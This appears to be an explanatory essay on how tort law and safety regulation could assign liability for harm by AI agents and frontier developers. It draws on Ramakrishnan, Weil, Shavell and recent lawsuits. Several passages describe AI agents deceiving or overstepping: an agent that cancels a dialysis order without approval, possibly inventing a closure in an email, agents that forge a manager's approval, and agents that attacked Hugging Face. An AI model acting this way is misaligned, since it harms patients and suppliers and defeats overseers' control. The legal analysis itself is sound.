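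The presumption is also much wider than the rule Ayres and Balkin model it on. US tort law treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, while the presumption covers foreseeable results, which may be quite unlikely. If courts applied the presumption literally, they would have to treat many ordinary accidents as intentional, which would matter wherever the law punishes intentional harm more severely.

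### Negligence with a wider duty of care

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for keeping negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. Negligence covers everything a developer does, including storing a model insecurely or running it only inside the company, and it lets courts consider a model's benefits. But he thinks courts need to extend it in two ways.

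The first problem is that negligence law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an accounting firm had carelessly certified, and New York's highest court refused to let it sue the firm for negligence. For the same reason, the supplier could not sue the purchasing agent's developer for negligence, even if the developer had never tested whether the agent would make false statements. Ramakrishnan compares this with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making clever remarks about the market. The trader owes nothing to a listener who loses money by acting on those remarks, and existing doctrine provides no basis for treating an AI agent that commits fraud differently from the parrot.

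Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The claimant would have to prove that the developer was careless, that the agent behaved in this way, and that its behaviour caused the loss. A general duty to prevent fraud by others would be too broad, because a programming teacher could then face a lawsuit whenever a former pupil committed fraud online. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for careless supervision of the employee responsible. A developer has an even closer connection to its agent than an employer has to an employee, because the developer made the agent.

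Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and security. He suggests that a court could base a new duty on the federal hacking statute. This duty could also have helped Hugging Face.

His other proposal, the behavioural malfunction doctrine, makes carelessness easier to prove. A claimant would normally need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, but Ramakrishnan points out that many people at the leading independent testing organisations used to work for the large AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. Under his doctrine, if an agent's conduct closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, that could be enough evidence of carelessness to take the case to a jury, which could find for either side. In a stronger version, the developer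 would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Either way, the claimant would still have to prove causation and injury.

The doctrine resembles the inference of carelessness that courts draw when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, but it relies on a comparison to human wrongdoing instead of everyday experience of barrels. That comparison can be difficult. If the agent's logs show that it invented the closure of the dialysis unit to make the cancellation go smoothly, a person who did the same would have committed deceit, and the supplier's claim could go to the jury. If the agent wrongly concluded from incomplete stock records that the unit had closed, a person would only have made a mistake, and the supplier would need other evidence of carelessness. The claimant may therefore avoid having to investigate the developer's conduct but have to investigate the agent's reasoning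 instead.

The patient cannot use the comparison, because cancelling an order is not a crime. But Ramakrishnan would also consider applying the doctrine when a model violates a clear safety expectation that its users or third parties hold. The patient could argue that everyone expects purchasing software not to cut off dialysis supplies without asking. The developer might answer that it sold a general purchasing tool and knew nothing about dialysis. The patient loses if the jury accepts that the developer took reasonable care.

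### Vicarious liability and the standard for an artificial agent

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to AI agents. The company that bought an agent would have to pay if the agent did something that would be a tort if a person did it, even if no manager was at fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not think English law allows this today, but Parliament could adopt the rule.

The patient would still have to show that the agent did something wrong. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in showing this for intentional torts, because an agent that pursues means to achieve its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He disagrees with Ayres and Balkin on this point. Carelessness is harder to show, because it often consists of giving too little weight to a risk, and a model may produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could examine.

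A court could compare error rates instead. If doctors misdiagnose a disease in 5 per cent of cases and a model does so in 3 per cent, the model would seem to meet the standard of care. But that comparison does not help a patient whom the model misdiagnosed and any competent doctor would have diagnosed correctly. Ramakrishnan also points out that once nearly all doctors use the model, its error rate and theirs will be about the same, so the model can never fall below the standard.

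General-purpose agents also lack an obvious comparison group. A court could compare the purchasing agent with human buyers, with other purchasing agents, or with every agent built on the same model. It would have to decide whether to count software that another firm had added. Each choice could produce a different standard, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose.

Focusing on the agent's conduct can also let a careless developer escape liability. Suppose a developer carelessly connects a chatbot to an unreliable database, and as a result the chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe. The chatbot may have acted reasonably on the information it had. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a company's chatbots and a week later asks a different one about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation,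 but the company could have connected the two.

Vicarious liability also has limits. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does for purely private reasons. By analogy, if an agent sent to buy party supplies starts an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger, its user may not be liable. The rule would also be hard to apply to a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the model no longer works for the developer.

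These problems are less serious for the patient. The agent was doing a job that human buyers still do, and a competent buyer would probably have called the hospital before cancelling a medical order. By that standard, the purchasing company would have to compensate the patient, even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. The supplier would also have a claim against the company if the agent's email amounted to deceit.

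### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that US courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity and so apply strict liability to it. One of his reasons is that if nobody understands why a model malfunctioned, a person suing for negligence may be unable to show that a missing precaution would have prevented the harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court can find that the act caused it.

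Another argument for strict liability is economic. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that companies will do too much of a dangerous activity if other people bear part of its cost. But even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than any developer has.

Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which are damages beyond what is needed to compensate the victim. When a developer causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of a much larger one, the court would charge it for the larger risk as well. Suppose that a release carries a probability *q* of a disaster that costs *H*, and a probability *p* of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the disaster, the punitive damages after the smaller accident would have to be

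*q* × *H* / *p*

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, *H* is $1 trillion and *p* is 1 in 10, the expected cost of the disaster is $100 million and the punitive damages come to $1 billion.

The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of accident Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that a developer had lost control of powerful agents. The cancelled dialysis order reveals much less about the risk of catastrophe, so the patient could expect little or nothing beyond compensation.

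US law would have to change for this to work. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of harm, punitive damages of $1 billion would be a hundred times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

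The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a narrower form of strict liability for US states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for harm that reaches one of four thresholds:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
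- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The bill covers companies that develop or control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. If several such developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Deployers and users would not be liable, and a contract could not make them cover the developer's costs. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers someone needs to run a copy, would be liable for harm in the five years after publication, but only if it was reasonably foreseeable.

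The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies the bill partly on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. The injured dialysis patient has the same difficulty, but the bill would help only if the developer's models had also substantially injured at least 499 other people, in the same event or within the same 12 months. Otherwise, the patient would have to use the existing rules.

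Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it ignores both misuse and the benefits that developers do not capture. For example, a chatbot might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's cryptocurrency wallets. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the thefts, even though it had only built a good teacher. The rule would also discourage useful answers. A developer earns little from telling someone the safe dose of a common medicine, and most of the benefit goes to the user. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the chatbot refuse to give it.

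Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits and let liability deal with the harms. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine. The developer would keep the subsidy whether or not its chatbot answered, so it would still save money if the chatbot refused. A government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would require expertise that it probably does not have.

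The model bill's thresholds avoid part of this problem, because the thefts and a single overdose fall far below them. But the 100 deaths can add up over a year across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to that many deaths by answering ordinary medical questions, even if it saved many more lives, and the bill does not subtract the lives saved.

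A legislature could instead limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it could define them clearly. An agent that can attack power grids on its own would qualify, but it is less clear whether one that can find flaws in complicated software would, since defenders need that ability too.

He also argues that strict liability can give a developer close to bankruptcy less reason to be careful than negligence does. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the less harmful release. Under negligence, that choice might persuade a jury that the developer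 had been careful, and the developer would then pay nothing.

### AI systems as products

Product liability avoids some of these problems because a developer pays only for harms caused by a defect, which the claimant has to prove. To recover damages from the manufacturer, the patient would have to show that the purchasing agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, but US courts are still deciding whether it is one.

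The leading US case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's chatbots had drawn him into harmful conversations. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead but rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

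Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says the ruling treats the app as a product when the alleged defect is in its design, but not when it is in the ideas or expressions within the app. Ramakrishnan also thinks the judge held that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will resolve the disagreement in that case.

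On Winston & Strawn's reading, the ruling may help victims of agents more than victims of chatbots. Chatbots often cause harm through what they say, so their design is hard to separate from expression. But the patient's injury came from a cancelled order, and leaving out the approval step was a design choice.

More cases have followed. In February 2026, a California court decided to handle twelve lawsuits against OpenAI together, the National Law Review reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026) coordinates the lawsuits, and the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge let a related suit, about a man who killed his mother and himself, continue alongside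 the state cases. The ruling was about overlapping proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. It made this claim, among other arguments, in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The number of claims is still growing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted new complaints from eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in one week in October.

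Courts have disagreed about whether ordinary software counts as a product. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one. In California, a state judge refused to treat social media platforms as products, but a federal judge allowed product liability claims about some of their features.

Even a clear answer would leave gaps, because product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI had never released the research prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could not have brought a product liability claim for harm the prototype did. Courts also tend to ask what a buyer would expect. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser that they said the bombers had used. A federal appeal court rejected their design claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a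 farmer would expect. The dialysis patient likewise did not buy the purchasing agent, and the company that did may have cared mainly about cheaper supplies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would define the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would have to consider whether a person could have understood and stopped the model in time to prevent the harm, and whether the developer tested it properly. A stop button that nobody could realistically use would not be enough. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume they would have counted against it.

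This bill would help the patient much more than the catastrophic harm bill. A single injury is enough for a claim, the lack of human approval for cancellations would count as evidence of a defect, and the rule on records addresses the patient's lack of information. The patient could also sue the purchasing company, because the bill covers deployers whose conduct contributed to the harm.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that no single rule suits every use of AI, and that different uses and harms call for negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation. They also think people exaggerate the "black box" problem, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how a model reached its decision. Their approach suits a self-driving car better than a general-purpose agent that may buy supplies, give medical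 advice and write software on the same day. With such an agent, a court would have to decide which activity caused the harm before it could choose a rule.

The American Law Institute is preparing principles on civil liability for AI, led by law professor Mark Geistfeld. In June 2026, he wrote on the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, that many scholars think AI's opacity will usually make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. He had earlier argued that such difficulties of proof help justify strict product liability. The principles will not bind any court, but the institute's work can be influential. Its 1965 statement of strict product liability, section 402A, helped spread that rule across the United States.

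### The same accident under each rule

The table applies the proposals to the cancelled order and the false email. Its example of strict liability is the catastrophic harm bill, because a general strict liability rule would simply make the developer pay for the patient's injury.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Who pays the patient | Can the supplier recover $80,000? | If everyone took reasonable care |
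|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribed intentions and objective standards | Someone behind the agent was careless, and this caused the injury | The company or developer, whichever was careless | Yes, if the company was careless about the agent's emails | Nobody pays |
| Negligence with a wider duty and the malfunction doctrine | The agent violated a clear safety expectation and caused the injury; a jury may then infer carelessness | The developer | Perhaps, if the email would have been deceit by a person | Nobody pays if the jury accepts that the developer was careful |
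| Vicarious liability | A person who cancelled the order in the same way would have been careless | The purchasing company | Yes, if the email would have been deceit by a person | The company still pays |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | The model caused the injury, and the total harm reached a threshold | Nobody, because one injury is too few | No | The developer pays only above a threshold |
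| Product liability | The agent is a product, and a defect caused the injury | The developer | Usually not, because the loss is only financial | Usually nobody pays for a flaw in the design |

Vicarious liability gives the patient the best chance of compensation, and the case for it is strongest when an agent takes over a job that people still do. The company would have paid for harm caused by a careless human buyer, and it should not avoid that cost by switching to software. A court could also judge the agent by the standard of a competent buyer. This argument weakens as human buyers disappear, or when an agent does something no employee ever did. The patient would need a separate claim in negligence or product liability for the developer's own mistakes.

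None of these rules requires anyone to examine the agent before it injures the patient. The threat of damages might persuade the company to check its stock records and discover that one ward keeps its own, but the company could also decide to take the risk. An outsider who suspected a problem would have no right to investigate. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks at all. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Two years later, as AI develops dangerous abilities, he wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

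## When rules set in advance work better than lawsuits

Economists were comparing lawsuits with safety rules long before AI agents became a concern. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

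Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that someone cutting down a tree in the garden knows much better than any official whether it could hit the neighbour's garage. The threat of a lawsuit leaves the decision to that person. But when a chemical may cause cancer, an agency with its own scientists may know more about the danger than the firms that use it.

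A defendant's ability to pay matters because a lawsuit cannot recover more than the defendant owns. If a hotel burns down with its guests inside, the owner may be unable to compensate every family, so the threat of damages gives the owner too little reason to install sprinklers. Lawsuits also fail when victims cannot tell who harmed them. A person with lung cancer may never learn whether the workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it.

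Lawsuits often cost less to administer than rules set in advance, because they cost nothing until someone suffers harm, while inspectors must be paid every year. But a lawsuit is expensive once it starts. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

### A firm with too little to lose

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one. A large company can also be judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it can pay for.

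Suppose a developer with assets of $1 billion runs AI agents that control chemical plants. Each year the agents have a 1 per cent chance of releasing a toxic gas that would cause $10 billion of injuries and property damage. A monitoring system that costs $30 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm would fall by 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so society would gain $20 million a year after paying for the system.

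The developer can lose at most $1 billion, so under strict liability the system reduces its expected payments by only 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million a year. Negligence gives it a stronger incentive. A court using Hand's formula would find the developer careless if it left out a $30 million precaution that prevents $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would owe nothing if it had installed the system and the gas still escaped. Installing the system would therefore save the developer its whole expected liability, 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million. Both savings are less than the $30 million cost, so the developer would not install the system under either rule.

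The developer would need assets of $3 billion before the system was worth buying under negligence, and $6 billion under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that a firm needs fewer assets to have reason to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. The chance of escaping a lawsuit further weakens the incentive to take care. If victims could trace the gas to the developer only half the time, the threshold under negligence would double to $6 billion. Under strict liability, even a developer with unlimited money would not buy the system, because it would save the developer only $25 million.

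Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. He gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of disaster. An advanced programme costs $50 million and reduces that chance to 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1 per cent. He argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive programme.

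His figures support this for the advanced programme, which costs $40 million more than the basic one and could save the developer up to $50 million in expected liability. They do not support it for the comprehensive programme, which costs another $150 million but would save a developer that already has the advanced one at most $25 million. The threat of damages would therefore not persuade the developer to upgrade, though fear for its reputation might. Society would gain a net $650 million a year from the upgrade, assuming that all these figures are annual.

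A judgment-proof firm may also start a business that should not exist. Without monitoring, the chemical plant agents cause $100 million of expected harm a year, of which the developer bears $10 million. If the business earns $20 million a year before any damages, the developer will run it and gain $10 million a year, while everyone else loses $90 million.

The threat of bankruptcy can also distort a developer's decisions after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster and expects to lose the lawsuit. Until the court rules, it has little more to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it. He worries that such a developer would race even faster towards more powerful AI.

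Even a rich defendant cannot fully compensate someone who has died. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* presents a model in which negligence liability alone works badly when victims recover only part of their losses, and adding safety standards can help.

### A regulator that demands too much

A regulator could order the developer to install the $30 million system before any gas leak occurred, regardless of the developer's assets.

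But the regulator has to know which precaution is worth buying. Suppose it orders a more elaborate system that costs $80 million a year and reduces the risk by the same amount. Society then pays $80 million to prevent $50 million of harm, and loses $30 million a year. A developer with enough money to pay for a disaster would not buy that system voluntarily. The regulator might order it, though, if it believed that the system would cut the chance of a leak to 0.1 per cent and so prevent $90 million of harm. The developer would probably object, but nearly every firm tells its regulator that rules cost too much, and some of them exaggerate.

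In this example, the right order gains $20 million a year and the wrong one loses $30 million, so the regulator has to choose correctly more than 60 per cent of the time to do any good on average. It could be wrong much more often if the possible harm were $100 billion. The cheaper system would then prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, and even the $80 million system would be worth far more than it cost.

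### Using lawsuits and rules together

Shavell's formal model shows how each method can make up for the other's errors. A firm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimises the total cost

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. More dangerous firms, with a higher *h*, should therefore spend more.

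If the law relies on liability alone, a firm with assets *y* that faces a probability *q* of a lawsuit after an accident minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) means the smaller of the two. The firm takes too little care whenever it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full. It does know how dangerous it is, however, so more dangerous firms still take more care, until the harm they could do exceeds their assets.

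With regulation alone, nobody escapes, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry and not which firm has which value. It has to set one standard *s* for everyone, and it does best by minimising

*s* + *p*(*s*) × E(*h*)

where E(*h*) is the average harm. The standard suits an average firm. It makes safer firms spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

When the law uses both safety standards and liability, every firm meets the standard, and the more dangerous firms exceed it because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can then lower the standard so that safer firms take fewer unnecessary precautions, while liability keeps the more dangerous firms careful. Shavell found that this combination works better than either method alone as long as liability is imperfect but not too weak.

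In his numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard under regulation alone requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 each and a 90 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. It rises to $76 if firms have $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance, and returns to $86.12 if they have $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance. At that point liability adds nothing, because no firm does more than the standard requires.

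That last case is the important one for AI. In Shavell's model, lawsuits add little to a developer's precautions against a disaster that would cost many times what it owns, so the regulatory standard has to be as strict as it would be without them. When a developer could pay for most of the harm it might do, regulation can be lighter because the courts will deal with whatever it misses, as people sometimes argue.

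Shavell also considered a regulator that knows about a danger common to every firm when the firms do not. The greater the danger, the stricter the best standard, and if the danger is low enough, the regulator should set no standard. An agency that received confidential incident reports from every AI developer might have this advantage, because it could recognise a pattern in failures that each developer had seen only once.

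### When a company cannot predict the court

A company rich enough to pay for any accident can still take the wrong amount of care if it does not know what a court will count as careless. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, modelled such a company under negligence. If it takes precautions *x*, these cost *C*(*x*) and leave expected harm of *A*(*x*). *R*(*x*) is the probability that a court will later decide that *x* was not enough. The company minimises

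*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

Extra precautions reduce the harm the company may have to pay for and make a court less likely to find it careless. If the company knows roughly how much care the court will require, it tends to spend too much on precautions, because a little more spending takes it safely above that level. It tends to spend too little when the required level is very uncertain, because a little more spending then hardly changes its chances of being found careless.

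Both errors can happen in the chemical plant example, even if the developer can pay the full $10 billion. Suppose the developer thinks a court would find it careless 40 per cent of the time without the monitoring system and 35 per cent of the time with it. Its expected cost is $40 million a year without the system (0.4 × $100 million) and $47.5 million with it ($30 million for the system plus 0.35 × $50 million). The developer therefore skips the system, even though society needs it.

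Now suppose the developer is sure that a court would require the system, and thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the court would also require an extra check. The check costs $8 million a year and prevents only $2 million of harm. Leaving it out would expose the developer to 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, of expected liability. Since that is more than the check costs, the developer buys it, wasting $6 million a year.

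A legal minimum can correct the underspending. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the company does not expect a court to require less care than the regulator did, so a higher minimum makes it spend more. They found that the best minimum is generally below the ideal level of care, because the risk of losing in court leads the company to take the remaining care. If companies already spend too much, a minimum increases the waste. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a mild assumption that the argument needs.

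Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could say what reasonable care involved. AI agents are in a similar position now, which suggests that their developers are more likely to take too little care than too much. With a familiar complaint, such as one about a chatbot's advice on medicines, developers can guess what a court would want and may be more likely to take too much care.

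### Compulsory insurance

Many places require drivers to carry liability insurance, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers. The chemical plant developer would not buy $10 billion of cover voluntarily, because a premium that matched the expected harm would be $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of it would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

If the law made the developer buy full cover under strict liability, the premium would depend on what the insurer could observe. An insurer that could confirm that the monitoring system was running would charge $50 million instead of $100 million, so the developer would spend $30 million on the system to save $50 million. The developer would also have to pay for the remaining risk, so it would stay in business only if the business was worth that much. A rule that only required the monitoring system would not ensure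 this.

An insurer that could not tell whether the developer had installed the system would charge the same premium either way. The developer would save nothing by installing it and would no longer risk losing its own $1 billion. Shavell concluded that compulsory full insurance can give a firm less reason to be careful than it would have with no insurance.

He thought that insurers could check equipment more easily than behaviour such as how well a power company trains the operators of a nuclear plant. An AI insurer could likewise verify that a developer had monitoring software more easily than whether anyone would act on an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI reportedly continued its evaluation after receiving an alert.

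Car insurers set prices using records of millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI disasters. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the fair premium for $10 billion of cover is between $10 million and $200 million. The insurer could charge the higher price, which would penalise careful developers, or refuse to sell. If every insurer refused, compulsory insurance would amount to an unintended ban. Many claims might also arrive at once, because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey ran on three families of models, so one flaw could affect thousands of customers.

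A legislature might respond by requiring only as much cover as insurers will sell. If that limit were $1 billion, the monitoring system would reduce the premium by $5 million, and the developer would again decline to buy the system.

Shavell considered other remedies. A legislature could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some small firms that could pay for the expected harm and would have been careful. It could also extend liability to a richer parent company with some control over the firm. Criminal penalties can deter managers who would not mind losing the company's money, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that a prosecutor may have trouble proving that any of them knew enough to be guilty.

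### An office agent and a frontier developer

The four factors favor lawsuits at one end of the AI industry and rules set in advance at the other. Lawsuits work better for, say, an accounting firm with twelve employees that uses an agent to send invoices and chase late payments. The partners know their clients and can decide which accounts the agent may use, while a regulator would have to write one rule for accountants, florists and dentists. If the agent sends $15,000 to the wrong supplier, the client will notice the missing money and know whom to blame, and the firm can probably afford to repay it. Inspecting 200,000 firms like this one at $500 each would cost $100 million a year, most of it spent on firms that never had an accident.

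Liability should therefore be the main way to control these risks, except when the harm is spread thinly across many people. If the agent leaks the details of 10,000 people and each loses $20, hardly anyone will sue, because a lawsuit costs far more than $20. A simple rule about which personal records an agent may open would protect them better.

A frontier developer, by contrast, could do more harm than it can pay for. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm, especially if criminals have used a stolen copy of the model. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Because there are few such developers, even thorough supervision would cost little compared with the damage they could cause.

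Only the developer's greater knowledge favours liability over rules set in advance, and even that is doubtful. A frontier developer understands its models better than any agency does, but Ramakrishnan points out that nobody yet understands some of the worst risks well, such as AI systems that evade human control. The developer's advantage is that it has the staff, models and computers to study those risks.

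An agency that ordered a particular training method would probably make the $80 million mistake sooner or later. It would need less knowledge to require the developer to investigate a danger, show its results and explain its precautions. Ramakrishnan quotes his earlier work with Dean Ball, which describes a range of possible rules for frontier developers. The lightest would require them to disclose their riskiest activities and report when a model seemed to have acquired a dangerous ability. Under the strictest, the government would supervise them as closely as it does nuclear plants.

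### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In Shavell's basic model, firms already know how dangerous their activities are. A frontier developer usually has to run tests to learn this. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and from disclosing what they find.

Suppose a developer suspects that its agents sometimes forge a manager's approval. A proper study would cost $2 million. If the study confirms the problem, the developer must either spend $20 million to fix it or keep a report on file that a claimant's lawyer may later read to a jury. If the developer never runs the study, it can say after an accident that nobody knew. Its lawyers might therefore advise against the study, even if they want the agents to be safe.

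Changing the liability rule does not solve this problem. Under negligence, a report that predicted the accident helps to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer's records may still show that its agent caused the harm. A developer that says nothing may never face a claim. Ramakrishnan thinks each rule makes the problem worse in a different respect. He accepts that the problem exists in every industry, but it troubles him more in AI because so much of the expertise and evidence is inside the companies that would be sued.

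Lawsuits can still encourage developers to take precautions, because a court can treat the failure to test as careless in itself, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents gains from finding a cheap way to prevent them. Lawsuits can also reveal what a company would rather hide. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped bring about car recalls. The complaint in the lawsuit over teenager Adam Raine's death by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, but that lawsuit, like most, came after the harm.

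Legislatures could make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or if it never hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had no such investigators. A developer could also pay more if it omitted a precaution that a comparable rival used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

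He doubts that these changes would be enough. They take effect only if someone sues and wins, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the extra damages. A legal duty to investigate, by contrast, requires the developer to run the study whatever its lawyers think. The developer might still design the study to find nothing, so someone outside the company would have to check the work.

### The case for relying mainly on liability

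Ramakrishnan defended tort law in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, arguing that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared and people still knew little about AI safety. Gabriel Weil made a similar case for liability that year. The argument about dangerous abilities has since weakened, as Ramakrishnan's change of mind shows, but the argument about limited knowledge still has force. Supporters of liability also have other arguments.

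Regulators may not know enough to write a sensible rule. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which contradict one another. A regulator that wrote one of them into law could forbid a hiring system that satisfied several others. A court can instead ask whether a particular applicant was treated unlawfully. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid technical rules on a subject, but a weaker reason to avoid requiring tests and disclosure, which would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack.

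Rules also become outdated. A law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may miss a later model that can do the same things with less computation. Laws also take time to pass and take effect. Colorado enacted rules on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, and Curl and Rozenshtein reported in March 2026 that the state had postponed them until at least June. The standard of reasonable care can change without new legislation, but it changes mainly when courts decide cases, and companies often settle first, as the parties in *Garcia* did. Waiting for a court to set the standard is a poor way to handle a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs. An agency that can amend its own rules could move faster than either a court or a legislature.

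A stronger objection is that established companies can capture agencies. A large developer can afford a compliance department and may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot meet. The agency will also need specialists, many of whom will have worked for the companies they supervise or may hope to. Legislatures can help protect smaller developers by applying rules only to the largest, as California's SB 53 does with some of its duties. Public reporting can help guard against favoritism by agency staff, because it lets outsiders see what the agency accepted. Companies can also influence a system based on liability by lobbying for limits on damages. Some economists add that a defendant facing a ruinous judgment has more reason to bribe or pressure a judge than a firm facing a modest fine has to corrupt an inspector.

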